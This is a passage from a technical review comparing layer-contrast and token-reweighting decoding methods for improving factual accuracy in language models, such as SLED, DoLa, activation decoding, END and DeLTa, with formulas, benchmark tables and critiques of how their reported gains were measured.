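Both p(i) and m(i) lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1. A top-k logit can therefore move by at most α/τ, whatever the early layers contain.

DoLa has no such limit. If a token's probability is 0.05 at the last layer and one in a billion at the premature layer, its log ratio is 17.7, so the token would beat almost any competitor that passed the plausibility constraint.

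The limit matters most when the model is confident. If the final layer gives one token a probability of 0.95 and the next 0.03, their logits differ by 3.46. With α at 1, SLED can narrow this gap by at most 1.92, even if the latent distribution m puts all its probability on the runner-up. With α at 2, it can narrow the gap by up to 3.84, so the runner-up can win, but only if m heavily favours it. DoLa's plausibility constraint would have removed the runner-up. SLED instead keeps a fixed number of tokens, so it retains unlikely ones when the model is confident and may discard reasonable ones when it is not.

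Zhang and colleagues also use the limit to explain why they don't put the raw differences between layers directly into the last step. Those differences can be any size and might add noise.

### Results on LLaMA-2

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' scores for plain decoding, then SLED. The open-ended column is TruthfulQA's combined truth and information score.

| Model | FACTOR Wikipedia | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | TruthfulQA open-ended | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
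|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.2 / 67.3 | 33.2 / 34.2 | 59.4 / 62.6 | 24.0 / 52.9 | 61.0 / 61.3 | 14.0 / 15.0 |
| 7B Chat | 56.8 / 64.7 | 35.6 / 37.1 | 57.5 / 63.9 | 38.7 / 55.7 | 63.7 / 64.7 | 21.1 / 21.2 |
| 13B | 63.7 / 70.9 | 33.7 / 34.2 | 62.8 / 63.6 | 23.3 / 33.3 | 66.1 / 66.8 | 28.7 / 29.3 |
| 13B Chat | 62.1 / 67.5 | 36.5 / 37.1 | 63.1 / 63.8 | 47.1 / 58.9 | 69.9 / 70.0 | 36.5 / 36.5 |
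| 70B | 72.8 / 77.5 | 33.7 / 35.1 | 61.1 / 64.9 | 18.5 / 43.7 | 75.2 / 75.2 | 56.3 / 57.1 |
| 70B Chat | 69.1 / 74.0 | 36.0 / 38.3 | 64.2 / 66.7 | 31.3 / 47.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 | 54.6 / 54.8 |

SLED's largest gains are on open-ended TruthfulQA, at 10 to 29 points, followed by FACTOR, at 5 to 9. The multiple-choice gains are smaller, partly because plain decoding is scored without the softmax here, just as the contrastive methods are. The change in MC3 ranges from −0.2 to 1.7 points.

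SLED does not reduce reasoning accuracy, but it improves it very little. It raises the GSM8K scores of the 7B and 13B chat models by 0.07 points each, which is one more correct answer per model if the test has the usual 1,319 problems.

Part of SLED's gain on open-ended questions comes from the model answering more often. The 70B base model declined to comment on 36.7% of the questions with plain decoding and 13.1% with SLED. Its attempted answers also improved. If the combined score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, that share rose from about 29% to 50% among the questions the model attempted.

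The abstract reports a gain of up to 20% over existing decoding methods. This appears to be SLED's lead over DoLa on this test, where the 7B base model scored 52.9% with SLED and 32.3% with DoLa. DoLa was at a disadvantage in these runs because every early layer was a candidate. On three sets of short factual questions, Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same restricted set of layers, mostly from the lower half, and SLED's lead was much smaller. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it was 2.4 points on TriviaQA, 0.9 on Natural Questions and 0.5 on HotpotQA. For the 13B chat model, it was between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

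SLED also produces less repetitive text than DoLa. With LLaMA-2-13B on StrategyQA and no repetition penalty, one measure of repetition was 7.6% for DoLa and 3.7% for SLED. Adding a penalty of 1.02 raised SLED's accuracy from 66.8% to 69.4%, a bigger gain than SLED had made over plain decoding. A penalty of 1.2, which suits DoLa, lowered SLED's accuracy to 60.9%.

SLED's output can be less repetitive than DoLa's without being more accurate. When asked whether one can see the moon in Wembley Arena, the model with DoLa repeated itself about London, the Earth and the sky. With SLED, it gave a short answer of no, explaining that London is in the Northern Hemisphere and wrongly placing the moon in the Southern.

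#### Adding SLED to other methods

SLED changes only the final logits, so it can be combined with methods that alter the model's activations or use a second model. Zhang and colleagues report that adding SLED improved all four methods they tried, but a fair test also compares each combination with SLED alone.

Combining SLED with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads in directions associated with truthful answers, works better than using either alone. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, intervention alone scored 36.6 on MC1, SLED alone 37.1, and the two together 43.3. Induce-then-contrast decoding, which contrasts the model with a copy fine-tuned to be untruthful, scored 46.3 alone and 46.9 with SLED, so most of the combined result comes from induce-then-contrast decoding.

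Adding two-model contrastive decoding to SLED did not improve MC1. The 13B chat model scored 37.1 with SLED alone, 36.5 with both methods and 28.2 with contrastive decoding alone. Activation decoding, which adjusts token probabilities by how sharply the prompt activates them, also didn't improve on SLED's MC1 score in any of the four LLaMA-2 models.

### What the ablations show

To test the choice of layers, Zhang and colleagues ran the 7B and 13B base models on a tenth of GSM8K. Contrasting with all early layers gave better results than using only the lower or upper half, the opposite of the pattern they criticise in DoLa. SLED also did well with a single early layer. If the tenth comes from the test set, it holds only about 130 problems, so each one changes accuracy by about 0.8 points. The result supports their advice to skip layer selection, but the sample is too small to show that every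 layer is useful.

They tested the rate and the scale on a subset of FACTOR. These are the accuracies for the 7B base model:

| Scale (k) | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 5 | Rate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 51.5 |
| 50 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 57.5 | 41.5 |

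On the same questions, plain decoding scored 52% and DoLa 58%. Zhang and colleagues take the grid as evidence of robustness because every setting with a rate of up to 5 beats plain decoding.

In the column for a rate of 0.01, no top-k logit can move by more than 0.01, so the correction from the early layers is negligible. Yet with a scale of 10, the model still scores 13.5 points above plain decoding, and the best setting in the grid adds only another 2.5. Most of the gain must therefore come from SLED's other change, which gives every token outside the top k a very low logit.

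This makes sense because FACTOR averages over all the tokens in a sentence, so after the cut-off a single token outside the top k outweighs the rest of the sentence. The result then depends mostly on how many such tokens each sentence contains, which has little to do with contrasting layers. A sentence with an altered name or date is likely to have more of them.

The other grids have the same pattern. For the 7B chat model, plain decoding scored 64%, and a rate of 0.01 with a scale of 20 scored 72.5%, matching the best result across all rates tested. For the 13B base model, plain decoding scored 57%, a rate of 0.01 with a scale of 10 scored 65%, and the best setting scored 67.5%. The scale matters more than the rate in that model, since most settings with a scale of 5 scored below plain decoding.

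The grids for the 13B base and chat models are identical in all 24 cells, so one of them was probably copied by mistake. All the scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 questions. With that few questions, chance can easily move a score by two or three points.

#### Why high rates fail

At a rate of 10, accuracy on this subset falls sharply, to as low as 41.5% for the 7B base model. This may be because the correction subtracts α · p(i) from each logit. It therefore lowers each token's logit in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that token, and only support from m offsets the reduction.

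Suppose m gives two tokens equal support and τ is 1. The correction cannot change their order if α is at most 2, because the gap between their logits is always at least twice the gap between their probabilities, but it can if α is larger. For example, tokens with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 have a logit gap of 1.25. The correction narrows this gap by 1.0 when α is 2 and by 1.5 when α is 3, which puts the less likely token first. When α is 10, even a token with a probability of 0.99 can rank below one with a probability of 0.005.

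Unreadable layers make this more likely because their nearly flat early exits give similar support to all the top tokens. The limit of α/τ therefore preserves the model's prediction only while α is small.

#### Using the estimate alone

Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler versions of SLED. One uses the latent distribution directly as the model's output. The other skips the cosines, scales the raw differences between layers to lie between −1 and 1, and averages them over the layers. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the results were as follows:

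| Version | FACTOR | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 56.8 | 35.6 | 57.5 | 32.1 |
| Latent distribution only | 63.6 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 26.3 |
| Scaled raw differences | 62.7 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 31.5 |
| SLED | 65.2 | 37.1 | 63.9 | 32.9 |

When used alone on TruthfulQA, the latent distribution that SLED recovers from the early layers does worse than plain decoding on all three measures. It helps only as a small adjustment to the final logits. This weakens the paper's recurring idea that the model holds correct latent knowledge but fails to express it.

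On FACTOR, all three versions score 6 to 8 points above plain decoding, as expected if they use the same top-k cut-off and the cut-off produces most of the gain.

### Google's tests in 2025

Zhang and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025. The new abstract replaces the LLaMA models named in the earlier one with Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight family), in sizes from 1 to 45 billion parameters. It still reports consistent improvements but no longer gives the 20% figure.

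A month later, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who co-wrote the paper, described SLED on Google's research blog in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*. They report tests on Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral models. On two challenging datasets, SLED improved accuracy by up to 16% over both the original model and DoLa, but slowed decoding slightly. They don't specify whether the 16% is relative or in percentage points. It is also the largest gain in the set, so it gives little idea of what a typical user should expect.

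Rashtchian and Juan write that SLED takes a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers, but the algorithm in the paper does something different. It builds an estimate from the difference between each early layer and the last one, averages these estimates, and uses the result to adjust the final logits.

SLED and a weighted average of the layers can give different answers. In the invented example, Seattle has a probability of 0.45 at both layer A and the final layer, so any weighted average of the two distributions also gives it 0.45. Olympia's average lies between 0.05 and 0.40, so Seattle wins whatever the weights. SLED picks Olympia because its probability was low at layer A and rose afterwards, whereas that low early probability reduces Olympia's average.

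The blog's example has the same problem. A shopper buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount, and a typical model writes "6 x 10 =" and leaves out the discount. Rashtchian and Juan say that many intermediate layers predict "x" instead of "=", which leads to the right calculation, 6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54. In the paper's similar problem about Eliza's overtime, the tokens listed for each layer are the top tokens of that layer's latent estimate, so a layer can support "x" in this sense without predicting it. The simplification is understandable for a general audience, but anyone who implemented SLED from the blog post would end up with a different method.

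### New settings for newer models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used SLED as a baseline for ActLCD, but found the original implementation too limited for testing newer models. They updated the code and contacted the SLED team to make sure they reproduced the method accurately. On four LLaMA-2 models, their version came within 0.7 points of the published StrategyQA and GSM8K scores, so the original reasoning results replicated well.

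They then searched for new settings on GSM8K. For each rate, the table shows the better result from two scales, 10 and 20. They tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite only at rates up to 2.

| Model | Plain decoding | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 60.1 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 53.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 36.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |
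| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 70.4 | 70.4 | 69.0 | – |

Raising the rate from 2 to 3 lowers the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by 17 to 19 points. The drop occurs just as the correction becomes strong enough to reverse the order of two tokens with equal support from the early layers. In a long calculation, one such reversal can make the answer wrong. The documentation for Zhang and colleagues' code recommends rates from 0.5 to 3, so a user who starts at the top of that range could get much worse results.

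Even at the best settings, SLED gains less than one point on GSM8K in all five models. These results probably overstate the gains, because the best search scores for the first four models are the same as their main results, which suggests that Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose the settings on the test questions. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the main result is a loss of 1.4 points, which matches the search score for a rate of 2 and a scale of 20, although a rate of 1 and a scale of 10 had scored slightly above plain decoding.

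SLED's poor results on TruthfulQA in the same study, including the 14-point loss on GLM-4-9B, are harder to interpret. For LLaMA-2-7B, the example scripts for Zhang and colleagues' code use a rate of 2 and a scale of 10 on GSM8K, but a rate of 2.5 and a scale of 75 on TruthfulQA. Settings tuned on arithmetic may not suit questions about misconceptions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also gave SLED only the lower or the upper half of the layers, as they did with DoLa, so their tests do not cover the version that draws on all layers.

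Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that SLED tends to end long answers early. In their LongFact tests, it lowered recall, which depends on the number of correct facts, in all five models, by 13.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.6 in GLM-4-9B. The share of correct facts changed by less than one point in each model.

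## Reweighting tokens by entropy or by their path through the layers

Activation decoding, END and DeLTa do not choose a premature layer. They score each candidate token and use the scores to adjust the final prediction. In activation decoding, the score depends on which words in the prompt activate the token. In END, it depends on how the token's probability is spread over the upper layers, and in DeLTa, on the trend of its logits across layers. SLED also avoids relying on one layer, by pooling across layers, but these three methods treat each token more individually.

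### Activation decoding and the words of the prompt

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, start from the idea that a model that has learned a fact begins to retrieve it while processing the prompt. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the hidden state at "Music" may already encode "Apple". They test for this by applying the vocabulary head to the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at one upper layer, which they call the informative layer. This is usually layer 26 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

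Their first evidence comes from CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements with the subject marked. They counted an answer as activated if its token ranked among the top 50 at the last token of the subject. Of the model's correct answers, 81% were activated (226 of 278), compared with 24% of the incorrect ones (21 of 87). In a second set, where each wrong answer matched a false answer from the dataset, the figures were 63% and 37%. The first set leaves out 636 of the 1,000 sampled answers that were irrelevant to the question, so the gap applies to answers that were clearly right or wrong.

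Most prompts have no marked subject, so the decoding method uses every prompt token. For a candidate token v and a prompt of t tokens:

s(i, v) = the probability of v when the vocabulary head reads the informative layer at prompt token i

a(i, v) = exp( s(i, v) ) / Σ_m exp( s(m, v) )

E(v) = −Σ_i a(i, v) · ln a(i, v)

new probability of v ∝ exp( −λ · E(v) ) · p(v)

Here p(v) is the final layer's probability, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. E(v) is the contextual entropy, which is low when a few prompt tokens account for most of the candidate's activation and high when the activation is spread evenly across the prompt. The method adjusts only tokens that pass the plausibility constraint.

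On CounterFact, true answers tended to have lower contextual entropy than false ones. In a random pair of one true and one false answer, the true one had lower entropy about three-quarters of the time.

The prompt does not change while the model writes, so the program can compute E(v) once for all 32,000 tokens and reuse the values. On Natural Questions, activation decoding took 23% longer than greedy decoding and 7% less time than DoLa. One limitation is that each token keeps the same bonus or penalty for the whole answer, so "Rome" gets the same bonus at the point where the answer needs a city and three sentences later.

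#### How far the formula can move a token

As written, the formula can change token probabilities only slightly. Each s(i, v) is a probability, so exp(s) lies between 1 and 2.72, and no prompt token can have more than 2.72 times the share of another. This keeps E(v) within 0.123 of its maximum, ln t. Even with λ at 1, the adjustment can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most 13%.

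In the invented example, Seattle's final probability is 12.5% higher than Olympia's. Activation decoding could rank Olympia first only at full strength and with almost the most favourable activations possible. With a long prompt, the effect is usually even smaller. If one of 300 tokens fully activates the candidate and the others do not activate it at all, the gain is about 0.3%.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix skips the normalisation in the formula's second line and sums −s · ln s directly. This sum can vary much more, but it measures something different. A token with no support in the prompt gets a sum near zero, the best possible value, while a token with moderate support at many positions gets a penalty.

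The reported effects look too large for the normalised formula, so the pseudocode may be closer to what Chen and colleagues ran. In LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, for instance, activation decoding cut refusals on TruthfulQA from 30.0% to 15.7%. The pseudocode could also explain this drop. The standard TruthfulQA prompt, which *PruneCD* quotes, instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" when it is unsure, and under the pseudocode, moderate support for those words within the prompt would count against them.

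#### More answers, similar accuracy

On open-ended TruthfulQA, activation decoding raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 3.3 points in the 7B chat model, 4.8 in the 13B and 8.6 in the 70B. Nearly all of this gain came from the models answering more often. Among the questions they attempted, the share rose from 64% to 65% in the 7B model and fell from 67% to 66% in the other two. *PruneCD* found a similar pattern when it ran the official code on three newer Llama models and a Mistral model. The combined score rose in all four, but the share of truthful answers fell.

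The gains on short factual questions are smaller but more convincing, because a refusal earns no credit there. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 0.9 to 2.0 points on TriviaQA, 1.2 to 2.8 on Natural Questions and 1.4 to 1.8 on HotpotQA. Part of the gain depends on tuning. When Chen and colleagues chose the layer and λ on TruthfulQA instead, the 7B model's gain on TriviaQA shrank from 2.0 points to 0.6, slightly less than DoLa's, while the 13B model kept almost all of its gain.

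Chen and colleagues also scored TruthfulQA's multiple-choice answers by entropy alone instead of by the model's probabilities. With the LLaMA-2-7B base model, this raised MC2 from 43.4 to 61.1 but lowered MC1, which measures how often the best answer scores highest, from 28.5 to 27.1. This result is a reason to distrust large MC2 gains from scores that are not probabilities.

### END and the spread over the layers

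Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, object that DoLa applies one premature layer to every candidate, although different tokens gain probability at different depths. Their method, END (cross-layer Entropy eNhanced Decoding), follows each token separately. If P_l(v) is the early-exit probability of token v at layer l, and N is the last layer, then:

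q_l(v) = P_l(v) / Σ_i P_i(v)

H(v) = −Σ_l q_l(v) · ln q_l(v)

new score of v = exp( −λ · H(v) ) · P_N(v)

The sums run over a bucket of middle-to-upper layers. The paper omits the minus sign from the entropy formula, but the accompanying text makes sense only with it, because low entropy is supposed to mark a sharp rise. Without the minus sign, the method would favour flat paths.

Both methods multiply the final probability by exp(−λ × entropy), which makes their entropies easy to confuse:

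| | Contextual entropy (activation decoding) | Cross-layer entropy (END) |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads over | The tokens of the prompt | The layers in the bucket |
| Stays fixed | The layer | The position in the text |
| Timing | Once per prompt | At every new token |
| Low value | Few prompt tokens point to the candidate | Few layers hold most of its probability |

Suppose the bucket has four layers and λ is 1. Olympia jumps at the last layer, while Seattle has been likely throughout.

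| Token | Probability at the four layers | H | exp(−H) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.493 | 0.197 |
| Seattle | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.250 | 0.113 |

Olympia's probabilities across the four layers add up to 0.50, and the last layer accounts for 80% of that total, so the entropy is low. Seattle's probabilities are almost even, so its entropy is close to ln 4, the maximum for four layers. Olympia overtakes Seattle, as it did when DoLa subtracted layer A.

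Entropy does not depend on the order of the layers. If Olympia's probabilities ran in reverse order, from 0.40 down to 0.02, H would still be 0.71. Only the final probability in the formula prevents END from favouring a token whose probability has fallen in the later layers.

END can also reweight a token much more strongly than activation decoding. With n layers, H ranges from 0 to ln n, so the multiplier ranges from 1 down to 1/n^λ. For a bucket of 16 layers, the multiplier can vary 16-fold at λ = 1 and 4,096-fold at λ = 3. Wu and colleagues tuned λ between 1 and 3 for open-ended answers and between 0.25 and 0.5 for multiple-choice and short-answer tests. They also chose the bucket by validation, as DoLa does, so END still requires choosing a range of layers, though not a single layer.

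#### What rises sharply

The motivation for END was a heat map of token probabilities across the layers of LLaMA-2-7B as it begins the name "Sun Yat-sen". The probabilities of name-like tokens rise steeply in the upper layers, while those of other candidates rise gradually. Wu and colleagues conclude that a steep rise marks tokens associated with factual knowledge and correct answers.

The heat map supports only the first part of this. In it, a steep rise separates names from filler words but doesn't identify the right name. The tokens that rise steeply are Li, Ma, Lin, Dr, Sun and Chen, and most of them would begin someone else's name.

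This would explain why END makes answers more detailed. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the greedy answer says that Nixon was responding to allegations of illegal activity, and the END answer adds the date of the press conference and the name of an aide. Another question is what happens to a carp that swims up the waterfall on the Yellow River. The model declines to comment with greedy decoding or DoLa, but with END it answers that the carp will probably die because water pressure drops at the top. Wu and colleagues call this answer reasonable and truthful, but the explanation about water pressure looks made up.

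#### Large gains that shrink in other hands

The table gives END's open-ended TruthfulQA results for the LLaMA-2 chat models. Each cell lists the greedy decoding result first. The last column is the combined share divided by the share of questions the model attempted.

| Model | Truthful and informative | Refusals | Truthful and informative, among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.4 / 61.2 | 20.3 / 5.5 | 49.5 / 64.8 |
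| 13B | 47.4 / 63.0 | 13.6 / 2.6 | 54.8 / 64.7 |
| 70B | 37.7 / 62.6 | 26.8 / 7.2 | 51.5 / 67.4 |

Unlike activation decoding, END also improves the answers that the models attempt. But Wu and colleagues' greedy scores are well below those of Chen and colleagues for the same models, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn the old judge and they had to use a different one. Activation decoding also scores below DoLa in these runs, whereas it scored above DoLa in Chen and colleagues' runs.

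The multiple-choice scores change little. In the 7B model, MC1 rises from 33.5 to 34.4 and MC2 from 50.6 to 51.4, and in the larger models no score changes by more than 0.3. Part of the difference is due to the smaller λ, and part must be that a model can't raise its multiple-choice score by writing more or refusing less. If END made the model much better at telling truth from misconception, some of that improvement should appear when it ranks fixed answers.

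On short factual questions, END raised the 7B model's exact-match score from 44.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA and from 21.8% to 24.0% on Natural Questions. The gains on FACTOR were 0.2 to 1.7 points.

In later tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, END's open-ended gain varied widely. Wu and colleagues report a 22.9-point increase in the combined score, *PruneCD*, which had to reimplement END, found 10.9, and *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found 1.5. *PruneCD* also measured a 2.9-point loss on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, along with a fall from 66.0% to 61.8% on GSM8K.

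END did worse in Ryu and colleagues' other tests. On TriviaQA, exact matches fell from 35.7% to 24.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 35.2% to 13.5% in Mistral. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in generated biographies, Mistral's score fell from 47.0 to 21.6. Qwen2.5-7B lost only two or three points on each. In their runs, END took 83% longer per token than greedy decoding, whereas Wu and colleagues' throughput figures imply about 9% longer.

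Losses this large suggest a problem with the settings or the code, at least in part. Using the λ meant for open-ended answers on short ones could produce them. So could following Wu and colleagues' description literally, since it adjusts only the scores of tokens above the plausibility threshold and leaves the others unchanged. This is risky when λ is high. With λ at 3, Seattle's score in the example falls from 0.45 to 0.007, so it would lose to a token with a probability of 0.04, which is too low to pass the threshold.

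Wu and colleagues report that END disrupted open-ended answers in an older Mistral model, and conclude that it needs a model whose predictions are already reliable. In Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the combined score rose by 21 points while the share of truthful answers fell from 73.6% to 70.8%.

### DeLTa and the line through the logits

DeLTa, short for Decoding by Logit Trajectory-based approach, treats a token's logits at successive layers as a time series. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line to them by least squares, starting at a layer N_mid and ending at the last layer, N:

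slope = covariance(layer number, logit) / variance(layer number)

intercept = mean logit − slope × mean layer number

new logit = intercept + slope × L

The program evaluates the line at layer L. If L is greater than N, the result is a predicted logit for a layer that does not exist. The program repeats this for every token that passes the plausibility constraint, then applies a softmax to turn the new logits into probabilities.

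Unlike the extrapolation of Das and colleagues, DeLTa fits logits instead of probabilities and does not subtract a premature layer. He and colleagues searched only six starting points, from N−6 to N−1, and two values of L, N and N + 0.5.

The DeLTa paper reports gains of up to 4.9 points on TruthfulQA, 8.1 on StrategyQA and 7.3 on GSM8K, all with Llama-3.1-8B. The table lists scores in the order plain sampling / filter only / DeLTa. The filter-only run applies the plausibility constraint without the fitted line.

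| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 / 60.7 / 65.4 | 39.1 / 44.1 / 44.1 | 11.5 / 13.0 / 13.0 | 76.9 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 78.7 / 81.6 / 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 53.8 / 40.9 / 47.0 | 51.3 / 54.5 / 54.1 | 16.0 / 18.2 / 17.9 | 65.3 / 69.7 / 72.5 | 31.0 / 35.8 / 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 / 46.9 / 48.9 | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.8 | 14.0 / 16.4 / 16.4 | 64.0 / 66.0 / 72.1 | 42.8 / 47.8 / 50.1 |

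The filter control is a good idea, and it accounts for much of the headline gain. In these tests the model draws tokens at random, so removing unlikely ones helps by itself. The filter and DeLTa runs also use a repetition penalty of 1.2, while plain sampling uses none. With Llama-3.1-8B, DeLTa beats the filter by 2.0 points on TruthfulQA, 6.1 on StrategyQA and 2.3 on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, Mistral loses 6.8 points compared with plain sampling.

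#### Mostly smoothing

DeLTa rarely extrapolates with the settings that validation selected. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and test, L equals N, so the program evaluates the fitted line at the last real layer. These 13 include all three headline gains.

In five combinations, the line also starts at the second-last layer. With only two points to fit, the line passes through both, so its value at the last layer is the ordinary final logits, and DeLTa gives the same result as the filter alone. The reported scores match exactly in all five cases. He and colleagues nevertheless cite one of them, Qwen2.5-7B's result on TriviaQA, as a sign that DeLTa extracts knowledge beyond what filtering provides.

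In the other eight cases, reading the line at the last layer smooths the logits. For Llama-3.1-8B on StrategyQA and GSM8K, the line runs from layer 28 to layer 32, and working through the least-squares formula gives:

new logit = 0.6 · z₃₂ + 0.4 · z₃₁ + 0.2 · z₃₀ + 0 · z₂₉ − 0.2 · z₂₈

Here z₃₂ is the final logit, z₃₁ the logit one layer earlier, and so on. The result is mainly an average of the top three layers' logits, minus a small fraction of layer 28's. Averaging dampens a jump that happens only at the last layer, which is nearly the opposite of what END does.

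In the END example with Olympia and Seattle, using log probabilities as logits and setting L to the last layer, DeLTa lowers Olympia from 0.40 to 0.24 before the final softmax and leaves Seattle at 0.45. This widens Seattle's lead. Extending the line half a layer past the last layer raises Olympia to 0.39, still behind Seattle's 0.46. Olympia would take the lead only about 0.7 of a layer past the end, outside the range that He and colleagues searched. END and DeLTa are both presented as building on the rise of correct tokens in the upper layers, but they choose different cities from the same numbers.

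He and colleagues support the straight line by measuring how well it fits. R², the share of variation the line explains, reaches 0.8 to 0.9 when the line covers only the last few layers, and is lower and more variable when it starts at an earlier layer. Some of that difference is automatic, because a line fits fewer points more easily and fits any two perfectly.

The reported slowdown is large for such a simple calculation. Time per token rose from 30 to 154 milliseconds in Llama-3.1-8B and from 37 to 135 in Mistral, but only from 5.8 to 8.2 in Qwen. Most of the added time is probably avoidable. Because the new logits are a fixed weighted sum and the vocabulary head is linear, a program could combine the rescaled hidden states first and then apply the head once.

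### When the wrong token rises late

END favors tokens whose scores rise steeply in the late layers, and DeLTa would too if it extrapolated far enough. But a wrong token's score can rise in the same way, or more steeply.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, compared right and wrong answers about the same fact. They asked LLaMA-2-7B-Chat about each fact in several wordings and kept the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. With early exit, the right answers became readable well before the final layer and stayed readable, while the wrong answers became readable only in the last two layers. END would give these wrong answers low entropy and a large advantage.

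When Jiang and colleagues correct each layer's reading with the tuned lens, right answers appear around layer 20, and wrong answers are already present as tentative predictions before that. The late jump of a wrong answer may therefore partly reflect when early exit can first decode it, rather than when the model selects it. END uses the uncorrected readings, so the jump would distort its reweighting either way.

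A simple classifier detected wrong answers with 88% accuracy from these curves alone, so the path through the layers does carry information about truth. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples to recognise which shapes go with errors, whereas END starts from the assumption that steep curves indicate factual tokens.

Similar cases occur outside short factual questions. In *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe images. In several examples, the right word, such as "sheep", led until the late layers, where its probability dropped sharply and that of the wrong word, "dog", rose sharply. The probability of correct words that carried important information sometimes rose sharply in late layers too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model's general expectations override what the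 image shows. They regard the pattern as specific to models that process images, so it is only indirect evidence about text-only models.

In one text-only example from *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026), a model asked where a person was born favoured the correct answer, Vestfold, in its earliest layers but ended with Oslo. Ranade argues that no single rule can suit every path, because the useful evidence sometimes appears early and sometimes late. *TRACE* therefore applies one of three kinds of correction, depending on the shape of each path and the model's weights. With one fixed setting, it raised MC1 by an average of 12.3 points across 15 models and three tests. It works on a given list of possible answers, which is easier than generating text freely.

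Ryu and colleagues act on the doubt about steep rises in their method, DESCAPE. They switch off part of the computation in a block of seven layers and record how much a token's log probability drops. The drop is close to zero for function words and noticeable for names, numbers and other factual words. The largest drops occur more often for hallucinated words. They therefore give tokens a bonus for a moderate drop and a penalty for a drop above 3, which means that the block had multiplied the token's probability by more than about 20. In a pilot on 100 TruthfulQA questions, the penalty alone raised the combined score from 43.6 to 51.6, and the bonus alone raised it to 45.0. The block lies in the middle of the network in Llama and Qwen, so the results don't directly test late rises, but they suggest that more internal support for a token is not always better.

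Activation decoding does not depend on a rise through the layers, but it has a related problem when a prompt sharply activates a wrong answer. "Washington State" may activate Seattle as strongly as Olympia, and contextual entropy would then favour neither.

Even a perfect reweighting rule would leave many errors. Jiang and colleagues found that, at the layer where it did best, the right answer ranked first in only 31% of failed prompts, compared with 78% of successful ones. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found that the first token of the right answer was readable in the middle layers in a substantial fraction of failures, although the model output a different one. When they raised the right token's support to the level typical of the model's successes, it ranked first in most failures in most of the models. Most of the full answers were still wrong because the model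 then continued them incorrectly.

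## Replacing the early-exit prediction

A better rule for choosing the premature layer cannot help much if the vocabulary head cannot turn any candidate layer's hidden state into a meaningful prediction. PruneCD, layer skipping and LayerCake therefore take the weaker prediction from a version of the whole model that leaves out some layers or ignores some words. This version still runs through the top of the network, so the vocabulary head gets roughly the kind of hidden state it was trained on. Confident Decoding and DeLask work on the stronger prediction instead. They treat the late layers as a source of errors and do not subtract a weaker prediction.

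### How flat the early exits are

*PruneCD* judges a weaker prediction by two numbers. Flatness is the entropy of the distribution, and informativeness is how many of its 25 highest-scoring tokens are also in the full model's top 25. These are the averages over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prediction | Entropy | Top-25 tokens shared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | 25 |
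| DoLa's early exit | 11.75 | 0.43 |
| Model with some layers removed | 2.27 | 15.50 |

An average overlap of 0.43 means that on at least 57% of the prompts, the early exit's top 25 contained none of the full model's highest-ranked tokens.

The lack of overlap is better evidence than the entropy. The Hugging Face code skips a step that rescales the hidden state and multiplies each entry by its own learned weight. The missing rescaling could explain the flatness but not the lack of overlap, because rescaling alone cannot change the order of the tokens. Leaving out the learned weights can change the order, however, so a rerun with the full step restored would show how much of the problem comes from the model rather than the code. The averages also describe only the layer that DoLa picks, usually the lowest in its bucket, and higher layers are probably easier to read.

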